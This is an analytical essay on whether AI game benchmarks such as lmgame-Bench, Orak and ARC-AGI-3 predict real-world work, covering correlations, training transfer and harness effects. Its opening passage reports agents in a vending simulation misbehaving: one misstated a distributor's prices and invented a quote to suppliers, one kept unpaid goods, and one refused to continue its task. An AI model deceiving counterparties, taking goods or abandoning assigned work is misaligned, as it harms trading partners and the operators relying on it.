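The causes seem different, though. On Shallice and Burgess's account, patients fail because nothing around them brings an intention back to mind. In the typical vending failure, the agent did intend to restock the machine but tried too early because it had a false belief about a delivery. The resulting error report should have prompted it to check the inventory again, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion.

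Reminders offer a rough test of whether agents fail mainly because they forget their intentions. Patients did better on a task like the Six Elements Test when they occasionally heard a sound that carried no advice. Vending-Bench similarly sent agents a message telling them to continue their mission whenever they replied without using a tool. Sonnet got this message repeatedly after declaring its business closed and refused to carry on. In the worst run by another model, o3-mini, about 1,300 messages contained typed-out tool commands that the model never issued. These failures count against forgotten intentions as the main explanation, although this wasn't a controlled experiment and one model did recover after a long period of inactivity.

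One result does fit the idea that agents depended on outside prompts. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more. It seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day, perhaps because nothing prompted it to act anymore.

The newer problems resemble the patients' errors even less. Patients often break the rules of the Six Elements Test and lose points for it, whereas today's agents have broken ordinary rules of business while trying to increase the one number that their instructions told them to maximise. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less for each item than it really had. It gave another supplier an invented quote, which the supplier matched. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for.

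These different failures need different fixes. A timer might help a patient who forgets to switch tasks, but it wouldn't help an agent that is wrong about what is in its storeroom. That agent needs a harness that makes it check the inventory before it acts. An agent that cheats its suppliers needs a different goal or firmer limits on how it pursues its current one.

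## How game scores relate to other AI results, and whether game training transfers

Models that do well at games usually do well on other tests too. But the studies compare very few models, and nearly always compare games with other benchmarks, not with jobs. Training experiments test the link more directly, because if practice at a game makes a model better at something else, the two tasks must have something in common. Practice at games does help a little with other tasks, partly because the model learns to give its answers in the right form.

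### Six games and twenty other benchmarks

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 language models on six well-known video games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a room, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Tetris, the player fits falling shapes together. The others were 2048, Candy Crush, Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player looks for contradictions in witnesses' testimony.

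Excluding text-only models, 40% of runs without a harness did no better than random play. The harness described the game in words and kept notes on recent moves. For the grid puzzles, it read the board directly from the game's data. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play.

For eight of the models, *lmgame-Bench* also collected scores on 20 established benchmarks, covering subjects such as factual knowledge, mathematics, coding and puzzles. The models' ranking on Sokoban closely matched their rankings on mathematics and coding tests. Their rankings on Tetris and 2048 correlated with those on pattern recognition tests, and their ranking on Ace Attorney correlated with that on a language test.

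A regression then predicted the models' ranking on each game from five kinds of benchmark: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. It gave each kind the weight that made the predictions fit best. The table shows the two largest weights for each game and the correlation between predicted and actual rankings.

| Game | Two largest weights | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Coding 2.2, mathematics 2.2 | 0.93 |
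| Candy Crush | Physics 3.4, coding 2.5 | 0.86 |
| Ace Attorney | Language 3.4, mathematics 2.4 | 0.85 |
| Tetris | Coding 2.2, mathematics 2.0 | 0.83 |
| Super Mario Bros. | Physics 1.9, mathematics 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 2048 | Mathematics 1.9, physics 0.3 | 0.25 |

The regression fails for Super Mario Bros., where scores vary a lot from run to run, and for 2048, where scores correlated with puzzle tests that aren't among the five kinds. For Tetris and Ace Attorney, the published r equals the regression's constant term, so those two figures may include copying errors.

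*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern of correlations for four of the games. It uses the same eight models, 20 benchmarks and game scores, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its more useful result is that, on the three games where random play gives varying scores, models averaged 2.8 standard deviations above random play with the harness but only 0.009 without it. Correlations based on the scores without the harness would therefore have mostly reflected luck.

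### Finding hidden features in a table of scores

*lmgame-Bench* also used low-rank matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of scores using a few hidden features. The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark or game. The method gives each model an amount of each feature, and each column a weight for each feature. It predicts a model's score in a column by multiplying each amount by the corresponding weight and adding the results.

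Suppose there are two features, and a model has 0.8 of the first and 0.4 of the second. If a game's weights for those features are 50 and 25, the model's predicted score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 50. A computer starts with guesses for all the amounts and weights, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This process doesn't define what the features mean, so researchers name each feature after whatever the benchmarks with the largest weights for it seem to share.

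*lmgame-Bench* describes four features found in this way: language and general knowledge, coding, puzzle-solving, and physical reasoning. Sokoban had large weights for puzzle-solving and physical reasoning. Ace Attorney relied mostly on language, and Candy Crush mostly on puzzle-solving, with some coding. This suggests that each game draws on a mixture of abilities that other benchmarks test separately.

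But many different sets of features fit the same table equally well. Someone could replace the coding and language features with their sum and difference, change the weights to match, and get exactly the same predictions, though the new features would be much harder to name. *lmgame-Bench* acknowledges that the features don't have to correspond to anything people would recognise. It also describes the third feature inconsistently, as puzzle-solving in one place and as mathematical and spatial reasoning in another.

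The factorisation also has many free parameters for so little data. With eight models, about 25 columns and four features, it fits up to 132 numbers to about 200 scores. It can suggest which tests to compare next, but it is poor evidence that Sokoban measures a particular ability.

### What eight models can show

A correlation from a small sample is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. When r is 0.7, z is 0.87. With eight models, the standard error is 0.45, so the 95% interval for z is −0.01 to 1.74. Converting back to r gives an interval of about 0 to 0.94. With 13 models, the interval for r is 0.24 to 0.90.

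The regression's close fit could also be due to chance. An ordinary regression with five predictors and a constant, fitted to eight models, would account for an average of 5/7 of the variation even if every predictor were random noise. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85, roughly what the regression achieved for Ace Attorney, Tetris and Candy Crush. But all the published weights are zero or positive, and a regression that rules out negative weights fits noise less well, so the results may be better than chance. To find out, researchers would need to predict the rankings of models they hadn't used to choose the weights.

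The correlation between Sokoban and mathematics scores could also arise because only some of the models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The three that aren't, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, all scored zero on Sokoban even with the harness, while the five reasoning models all scored above zero. If those five also beat the other three at mathematics, but their order among themselves was random, the expected rank correlation between Sokoban and mathematics would still be about 0.74.

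This would be a real connection, because reasoning presumably helps with both. But a forecaster doesn't need a box-pushing game to find out whether a model reasons.

### Old models, new models and top models

Benchmark scores can correlate partly because newer models do better on all the tests, as Zhu's leaderboard showed. The correlation between release date and Zhu's leading factor works out to about 0.7. Two tests that each correlate at 0.7 with release date would correlate at about 0.5 with each other even if they had nothing else in common.

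The eight models in *lmgame-Bench* came out within about seven months of each other, so differences in age are less of a problem there. Llama 4 Maverick was one of the newer models and one of the worst at the games.

Including models of widely different ages raises the correlation between game scores and work scores, while comparing only the best models lowers it. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across all models, and the top models' game scores have half the standard deviation. If the same straight-line relation holds with the same scatter around it, the correlation among the top models will be only 0.55. A ten-point difference in game scores predicts the same average difference in work scores in both groups, but differences that large are less common among the top models.

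The same correlation can therefore be too high for one purpose and too low for another. A more basic limitation of the eight-model studies is that none of their 20 benchmarks measures paid work. A strong correlation between Sokoban and a coding test helps forecast how well models will do coding jobs only if the coding test itself predicts that.

A misleading link can also arise when a game score partly measures memory. In Ace Attorney, models did better when their output was closer to transcripts fans had posted online. This correlation disappeared after *lmgame-Bench* disguised the names, paraphrased the text and required explicit reasoning, and the models' ranking then matched judgements of how well they reasoned.

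### Exams that don't predict software repair

Some general tests seem to predict agents' performance badly. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained as assistants, with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults in real software. The base models were tested on general knowledge, short coding problems and school mathematics, and their scores on all three correlated only weakly with the finished models' scores. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on general knowledge differed by as much as 30 points on software repair.

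None of the three tests requires a model to act, see the result and adjust. Qin and colleagues think this is why the tests predict so badly, so they built a new one from records of agents and people completing tasks. For example, a question might give a model the first steps of a software repair and ask it to choose the best next step from several options. They generated the wrong answers partly by putting steps in the wrong order or leaving them out. Scores on this test correlated strongly with performance on software repair. Scores on a second set of questions, about online research, did too, which suggests that the test measures more than familiarity with software.

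This is encouraging for games, because most games also require repeated action and adjustment. But Qin and colleagues didn't test any games, and the contrast between the old tests and the new one may be weaker than it looks. Scores on the old tests had little room to vary, which would lower their correlations with anything. The old and new tests also covered different sets of models, because some developers hadn't released the base versions that the new test needed. Every model also had further training between the two measurements, so two base models with equal potential could end up with very different scores if only one developer trained its model to repair software.

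A program can check the answers to the new questions, just as it can check a win in a game. The result is therefore some evidence that a test with a crisp win condition can predict performance on longer tasks, provided its content comes from those tasks. But the longer tasks also had a crisp win condition, since automated tests decide whether a software repair has worked.

### One general ability or several

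Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as a(C − D) increases. Benchmarks with higher slopes better separate models of similar capability. The method lets Epoch compare models that have taken different tests, but it assumes that one underlying quantity largely determines the scores.

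If that assumption is right, a game could predict work well and still add nothing to a forecast that already uses the index. Suppose a game correlates at 0.8 with general capability, work correlates at 0.7 with it, and the game and the work have nothing else in common. The game will then correlate with the work at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The correlation would have to be higher than 0.56 to show that the game measures something relevant to the work beyond general capability.

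There is good evidence for a strong general factor, such as the one Zhu found, and games show a similar pattern. Across the 13 models in *lmgame-Bench*, scores with the harness give a rank correlation of 0.85 between Sokoban and Tetris, and 0.72 between Sokoban and Candy Crush.

The regression results also suggest that some games measure little that other benchmarks don't. If the correlation of 0.93 for Sokoban is accurate, the five kinds of benchmark already account for 86% of the variation in its rankings. The figure for 2048 is only 6%, so that game could measure much more that the others miss. But much of the unexplained variation may be noise, because the models' average scores on 2048 with the harness ranged only from about 105 to 129, and random play averaged 100.

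Other results are hard to explain with a single ability. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, tested 15 models on 12 video games. These are two of the models' average scores, out of 100:

| Model | Pokémon Red | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini | 0.0 | 91.7 |

Each score varied by less than four points between runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. One model is much better at exploring a world, and the other is much better at finding contradictions in testimony, or perhaps at recalling the script. Park and colleagues also had eight models fight each other in Street Fighter III. Minitron-8B won, although it is a small model whose average rank across the 12 games was only tenth.

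More recent models also change rank between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 80.1 on a new set of games with hidden rules, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 76.2, but Astra made far more money in the simulated vending business. The two tests use different harnesses, which could account for part of the reversal. The business also rewards skills, such as bargaining, that the games may not require.

Both views are probably partly right. A general factor explains most of the differences between a weak model and a strong one, but much less of the differences between two leading models, which have similar general capability. A specialised test is therefore most useful to someone choosing between leading models. To show that a game is such a test, researchers would have to predict performance at work from the general index alone, then check whether adding the game score improves the prediction for new models.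 *lmgame-Bench* instead predicted game scores from the other benchmarks.

### Finishing faster and learning hidden rules

*SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) is one of two benchmarks from October 2026 designed to make games more informative. It scores agents on how quickly they finish a game, because a record can nearly always be beaten. In Pokémon Blue, three models earned the first badge, so a test that checked only for the badge would rank them equally. But Claude Opus 5 took about 160,000 frames of game time and Grok 4.6 took 477,000, while the human record is about 40,000.

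The study also shows how much an agent's performance can depend on having a program to check its work. In one experiment, agents received a slow but successful run of SuperTux, a game like Super Mario Bros., and had 200 turns to make it faster. They could edit the list of button presses but got only one result per turn. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reduced the run from 9,498 frames to 9,428. When it could test up to 200 versions per turn, it got down to 1,847 frames, within 7% of the world record.

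Most freelance work has no equivalent of that scorer. A designer can't show a client 200 drafts every time she changes a logo. A high game score that relies on thousands of automatic checks may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on work where a person has to spend time on each check.

Giving the agent a successful run to start from could also make its result worse. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to find a route from scratch, with only one result per turn, it finished in 1,918 frames, nearly five times faster than when it was given the successful run. With that run as a starting point, it seems to have made small changes to a bad plan when it should have started again.

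Fujinuma and colleagues also compared two similar role-playing games, the famous Pokémon and the obscure Tuxemon. Across ten models, the rank correlation between the games was −0.18. They conclude that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one, possibly because models saw the popular game in training. But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.5, so the result is also compatible with a moderately strong relationship. In addition, no model improved the initial Pokémon run by more than 1%, so the Pokémon ranking depended on tiny differences.

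*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 newly invented text games so that agents won't already know them. The rules are hidden and often perverse. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. An agent plays each game five or ten times and has to learn the rules from the results.

In half of the games, the characters or layout change between attempts but the rules stay the same. To measure the effect of these changes, Li and colleagues also ran the same games without them. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the game stayed the same but by only 2.2 when it changed. Claude Opus 5's improvement dropped much less, from 4.1 points per attempt to 3.5. Some weaker agents had learned which actions worked, such as choosing the second item on a menu, but not why they worked.

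A model could learn a game's rules and still fail to plan around them. In a game about running a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were taboo for which guests, then gave early guests the only room that was safe for a later one. It planned ahead on its next attempt. Scores also depended on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's best scores averaged 57.0 in a general-purpose harness, which placed it eighth of 11 models. In OpenAI's own harness they averaged 74.3, which would have placed it fourth in the same ranking.

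Both studies describe abilities that would be valuable outside games. Fujinuma and colleagues ask whether agents can find strategies for problems that people haven't solved, and Li and colleagues give the example of learning to control a robot through unfamiliar commands. But neither study reports whether the agents that did best at its games also did best at other work. Li and colleagues measured transfer only between versions of the same game.

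### From AlphaGo to language models

Researchers can test whether getting better at a game makes a model better at anything else by training it on the game and then checking what else has changed. A correlation between game scores and other results can't show this.

Early game-playing systems offer little evidence that game training transfers. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but it could only take in Go positions and produce moves, so it couldn't attempt any other task. The methods behind such systems have been more widely useful. Fujinuma and colleagues cite research that applied MuZero, a later game-playing method from DeepMind, to video compression, but this required new training, and the system's skill at games didn't carry over.

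A language model trained on a game can at least attempt other tasks. *lmgame-Bench* trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. One copy practised Sokoban with a single box on a six-by-six board, and the other practised Tetris on a four-by-four board with two kinds of block. Both then took a range of other tests, and the table shows the percentage of problems each solved.

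| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, six-by-six board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, shown as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, shown as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| School mathematics, first attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
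| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

The biggest gain outside the two games was on the grid version of Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem, where Sokoban training more than tripled the success rate. This gain seems to have come from the game itself and not from reinforcement learning in general, because a copy of the model trained only on school mathematics improved at mathematics but little or not at all on Blocksworld, Sokoban or Tetris. Game training didn't help with mathematics and may have made the model worse at writing database queries.

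It is less clear that the model became better at planning. All three versions of Blocksworld use the same three-block problems, but the score didn't improve on the version in words. Sokoban also uses a grid of symbols, so practice may have taught the model to read grids. However, Sokoban training did raise the score on the version in words, from 34.0% to 44.9%, when the prompt didn't ask the model to write out its thinking. That was still well below the 64.7% the untrained model scored when it did write out its thinking.

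### Shopping after Sokoban

WebShop is the test in the table that looks least like a game. The model has to search a simulated online shop and buy an item that matches a request. *lmgame-Bench* treats the improvement from 7.0% to 19.1% on this test as evidence that skills learned in grid games can help with real-world decisions.

But changing the prompt helped far more than the training did. When the prompt no longer asked for written thinking, the untrained model's success rate rose from 7.0% to 37.9%. Under this prompt, two versions trained on Sokoban scored 41.8% and 43.8%, so training added only four to six points. With 256 test problems, a gain that small could easily be chance. Most of the original improvement probably came from the model learning to handle a prompt format that had been lowering its score.

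Learning to follow a format is useful because an agent that can't will also fail at real work. But leading models already follow formats reliably, so they probably have much less to gain from this kind of practice than a small model did in 2025. *lmgame-Bench* also doesn't report how the copy trained on mathematics did in the shop. That result would have shown whether any similar training produces the same benefit.

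Training on Tetris raised the model's score on the simplest version of the game from 9.0% to 49.5%, while its other abilities changed far less. A model that scored 49.5% without this training would presumably be much stronger in general, but here the score mostly reflects the training itself. If developers train models on the games that forecasters use, or on similar games, past correlations between scores on those games and performance on other work may no longer hold.

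Park and colleagues instead trained small models to imitate stronger ones. They collected about 11,000 examples of models such as GPT-4o reflecting, planning and acting in 12 video games, then trained two Llama models on them. The three-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0% to 8.4% on an easy version of WebShop and from 0% to 12.6% on a hard version. The one-billion-parameter model's score fell from 2.7% to 0.5% on the easy version and from 1.9% to 0% on the hard one.

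Transfer to new games was also limited. Park and colleagues tested it by leaving 2048 and Super Mario out of the training examples. The larger model's score rose from 0.1 to 3.1 out of 100 on 2048, and from 31.8 to 34.4 on Super Mario, the latter well within the variation between runs. In the games the models had trained on, much of the improvement came from producing valid actions more often. Neither model got any further in Baba Is You, a puzzle that requires the player to rearrange the rules of the game.

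It also isn't clear that the games caused the gains in WebShop. The small models learned to imitate how GPT-4o and other strong models reason and act, and they might have improved as much by imitating those models on another task, such as booking flights. To test this, researchers could train a second copy on an equal number of examples of the same strong models doing a task other than playing games, then compare both copies on WebShop.

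## ARC-AGI-3: how a set of games was solved within six months

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed goals, but players have to discover them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the benchmark on 25 March 2026, every leading AI model it tested scored below 1%. On 2 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Much of the rise came from better models, and a good deal came from letting the model retain its earlier reasoning.

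### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55 (the "semi-private" set) and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes their design. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

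In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern in the corner of the screen. The game gives no instructions, so the player has to discover that one key turns the container and another applies the paint, guess that the pattern is the target, and then plan the moves. Random moves are unlikely to succeed, because the designers checked that a million of them wouldn't complete any level after the tutorial.

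ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) completed every level. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

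### Counting moves

A player could get through some levels by trying everything, and the best entries in a trial competition in 2025 did roughly that. ARC Prize wanted to reward players who work out the rules, so it scores them on how few moves they make. If a typical person completes a level in h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI's score for the level is

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

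Suppose h is 10. An AI that takes 10 moves scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Only moves that act on the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

A game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. For example, a model that matches people on the first four levels of a six-level game but takes twice as many moves on the last two scores 0.25 on each of those two. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 6)/21, or about 61%, even though it completed every level. A model that matched people on the first five levels but failed the last would score 15/21, or about 71%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

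ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the cutoff's effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly earns almost nothing. But players have to complete the levels in order, so a model that was slow to learn the rules would also lose the chance to use them on later levels.

The pseudonymous critic momom2 argues that this system is close to a yes-or-no test of whether an AI matches the best humans. The objection was stronger at launch, when h was the number of moves taken by the second-best of ten people. ARC Prize changed h to the median for each level on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), after finding that an unlucky early choice could put the old target out of reach. It also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so that very efficient play on one level could make up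 for slower play on another.

The median still leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it describes a typical successful player. The critic is right that squaring severely penalizes slow play. A model that takes three times as many moves as people scores 11%, so a score of 0.5% doesn't mean that a model completed 0.5% of the levels.

### From below 1% to 100%

The table shows some of the scores on the semi-private games. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the results the foundation announced on 4 December. The standard harness is the same for every model and keeps only the model's own notes. The provider's harness also uses memory features that the model's developer built.

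| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (the best at launch) | 0.5% | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

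The results page gives one score per model but doesn't list the harness used. Fable's 97.7% presumably comes from Anthropic's own harness, since Faisal reports 81.2% for Fable in the standard one.

Early and late scores in the standard column are only roughly comparable, because ARC Prize estimated that the April changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. That is trivial beside Astra's 62.7% but as large as the best launch score. Opus 4.6 came third of four, with 0.25%, in the launch scores that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported under the old baseline, but it came first under the new one. The order of models below 1% therefore means very little, especially as ARC Prize runs each test only once.

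The instructions also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that GPT and Gemini models had been replying with a move but no notes, so they carried nothing useful forward. From June, the prompt told models explicitly that they could write notes for later turns. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. Some of them might have done better with the new prompt, but it seems very unlikely that a reminder to take notes would have brought them close to 60%.

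Nor has everyone solved the benchmark. In ARC Prize's own competition, whose winning programs are open source and can run offline, the best entry scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Several commercial models from the autumn are still far behind too. One pair of them is especially relevant to whether one puzzle score predicts another:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
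|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are older sets of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a pattern and applies it to a new grid. They also have crisp win conditions, but the solver doesn't have to explore. The two models are almost level on both sets and 70 points apart on the games. A difference in harness might explain part of that gap, but unless it explains a very large part, the older puzzles don't look like a good guide to the new games.

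### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* suggests that the models did not understand the public games. A score near zero was not enough to show this, because a model that understood the games but played slowly could also have scored near zero. The foundation wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 recorded runs, and checked the findings by hand.

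The most common failure was noticing what a move did without working out what it was for. In the painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook new games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and spent its moves testing rules that didn't apply.

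Sometimes a model won a level despite having the wrong theory of how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching spaces, but the model adapted its theory instead of dropping it, and got no further. A benchmark that counted only first-level wins would have recorded this run as a success.

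The two models had similar scores (0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7) but tended to fail differently. Opus settled on a theory quickly and stuck to it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to any long enough to make a plan. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect and then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

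These diagnoses are less certain than the scores. GPT-5.5's normal runs didn't show its reasoning, so ARC Prize relied on a separate run in which the model was prompted to explain itself. ARC Prize also gave conflicting accounts of Opus 4.7 in the reflection game. In its analysis, it wrote that Opus understood the mirrored movement by its fourth move, but in its June thread, it wrote that Opus took 136 moves to force its way through the level and never stated the rule.

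### What the model could remember

Another possible reason GPT-5.5 kept starting again is that it couldn't remember what it had already worked out. OpenAI investigated this after GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two features of the official harness that made the games harder to learn.

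First, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Each turn, the model had to work out the game again from its earlier moves and any brief notes it had written with them.

Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 screens fit. The sixth level of one public game takes people around 50 moves, so the harness could delete the start of the level before a model finished it.

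OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning. When the history gets too long, the model summarises it and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. OpenAI gives no score for either setting alone, so it isn't clear which one mattered more.

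The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. This doesn't show that Sol was the better player, because the public games seem to be easier. ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder, but the launch paper describes them as easier, and scores from the official harness fit the launch paper. Sol got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, while Opus 4.8 got 4.9% and 1.5%.

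The table in OpenAI's announcement of Astra has a similar problem. It lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol, but according to a footnote, Astra ran with the two settings changed. In the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement. The provider's harness added another 37 points.

ARC Prize also tested Astra at different levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. ARC Prize doesn't explain why low effort scored worse than no reasoning. Perhaps with reasoning turned off, Astra does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it thinks in private and then loses the result. The dip could be partly chance, since each setting was run only once, but there was no similar dip in the provider's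 harness, where reasoning effort made little difference.

### Which harness gives the right score

ARC Prize argues for a common interface on the grounds that a benchmark should measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who prepared it for the test. It has good evidence that preparation can make scores misleading. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. A forecaster who saw only the first result would have badly overestimated what the model could do in an unfamiliar game.

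OpenAI argues that every score already reflects a harness, so testers should use the one that customers get. It trained its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and they have that access in its products. A test that removes it measures how well the model performs under a condition that is rare in actual use.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

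This seems the right outcome, because nobody designed general memory features for these games, so the failure of the custom harnesses isn't evidence against them. The provider's harness also makes the comparison with people fairer, since human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. But a harness that stores the model's thoughts does some of its organising for it, much as an examiner does for a patient. The standard harness is a better test of whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down.

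GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest when each model runs in its provider's harness, but Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest in the standard one. The three leading developers' models in the earlier table are within three points of each other in their providers' harnesses, which is too close for single runs to rank them reliably. In the standard harness, they are spread over 31 points. The standard harness is therefore more useful for ranking the best models, while the providers' harnesses give a better idea of what a customer's agent could do in such a game.

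### How Astra played

In the standard harness, Astra developed its own shorthand for the notes it carried forward. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, or which cell to click to rotate an object. ARC Prize had seen other models do similar things, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. The notes also address the most common failure in the spring by turning observations about single moves into rules the model can plan with.

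In the provider's harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that an AI might finish a game but would need far more exploration than a person to do it. Instead, leading models now tend either not to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

This is an impressive result, though moves aren't the only measure of efficiency. ARC Prize paid people $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to think through a move when they could just try it. The model could think between moves with no time limit. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted.

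ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. People in the human study had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

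With these tools, Astra in effect wrote the formal planning problem itself, then used a program to search for a solution. Benchmarks such as Blocksworld supply the formal problem in advance. Many jobs require formulating a problem as well as solving it, so ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence about real work than a puzzle whose rules are given.

### Hidden goals in a closed world

In its spring analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize said that real tasks, like the games, require agents to explore, test theories and recover from mistakes. It predicted that agents' failures at work would often look exactly like their failures in the games. The prediction about failures may well be right, since an agent that can't revise a wrong theory in a game will probably have the same trouble at work.

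ARC Prize was more cautious when Astra succeeded. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system had general intelligence, and it didn't claim that Astra had it. It also stressed that the games, unlike the real world, are deterministic and closed-ended.

Determinism makes learning much easier. If the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, one careful experiment can establish a rule. A salesperson who loses a customer after raising a price can't be nearly as sure that the price was the cause. The player can also stop to think without anything in the game changing, while someone working for a client may have a deadline to meet.

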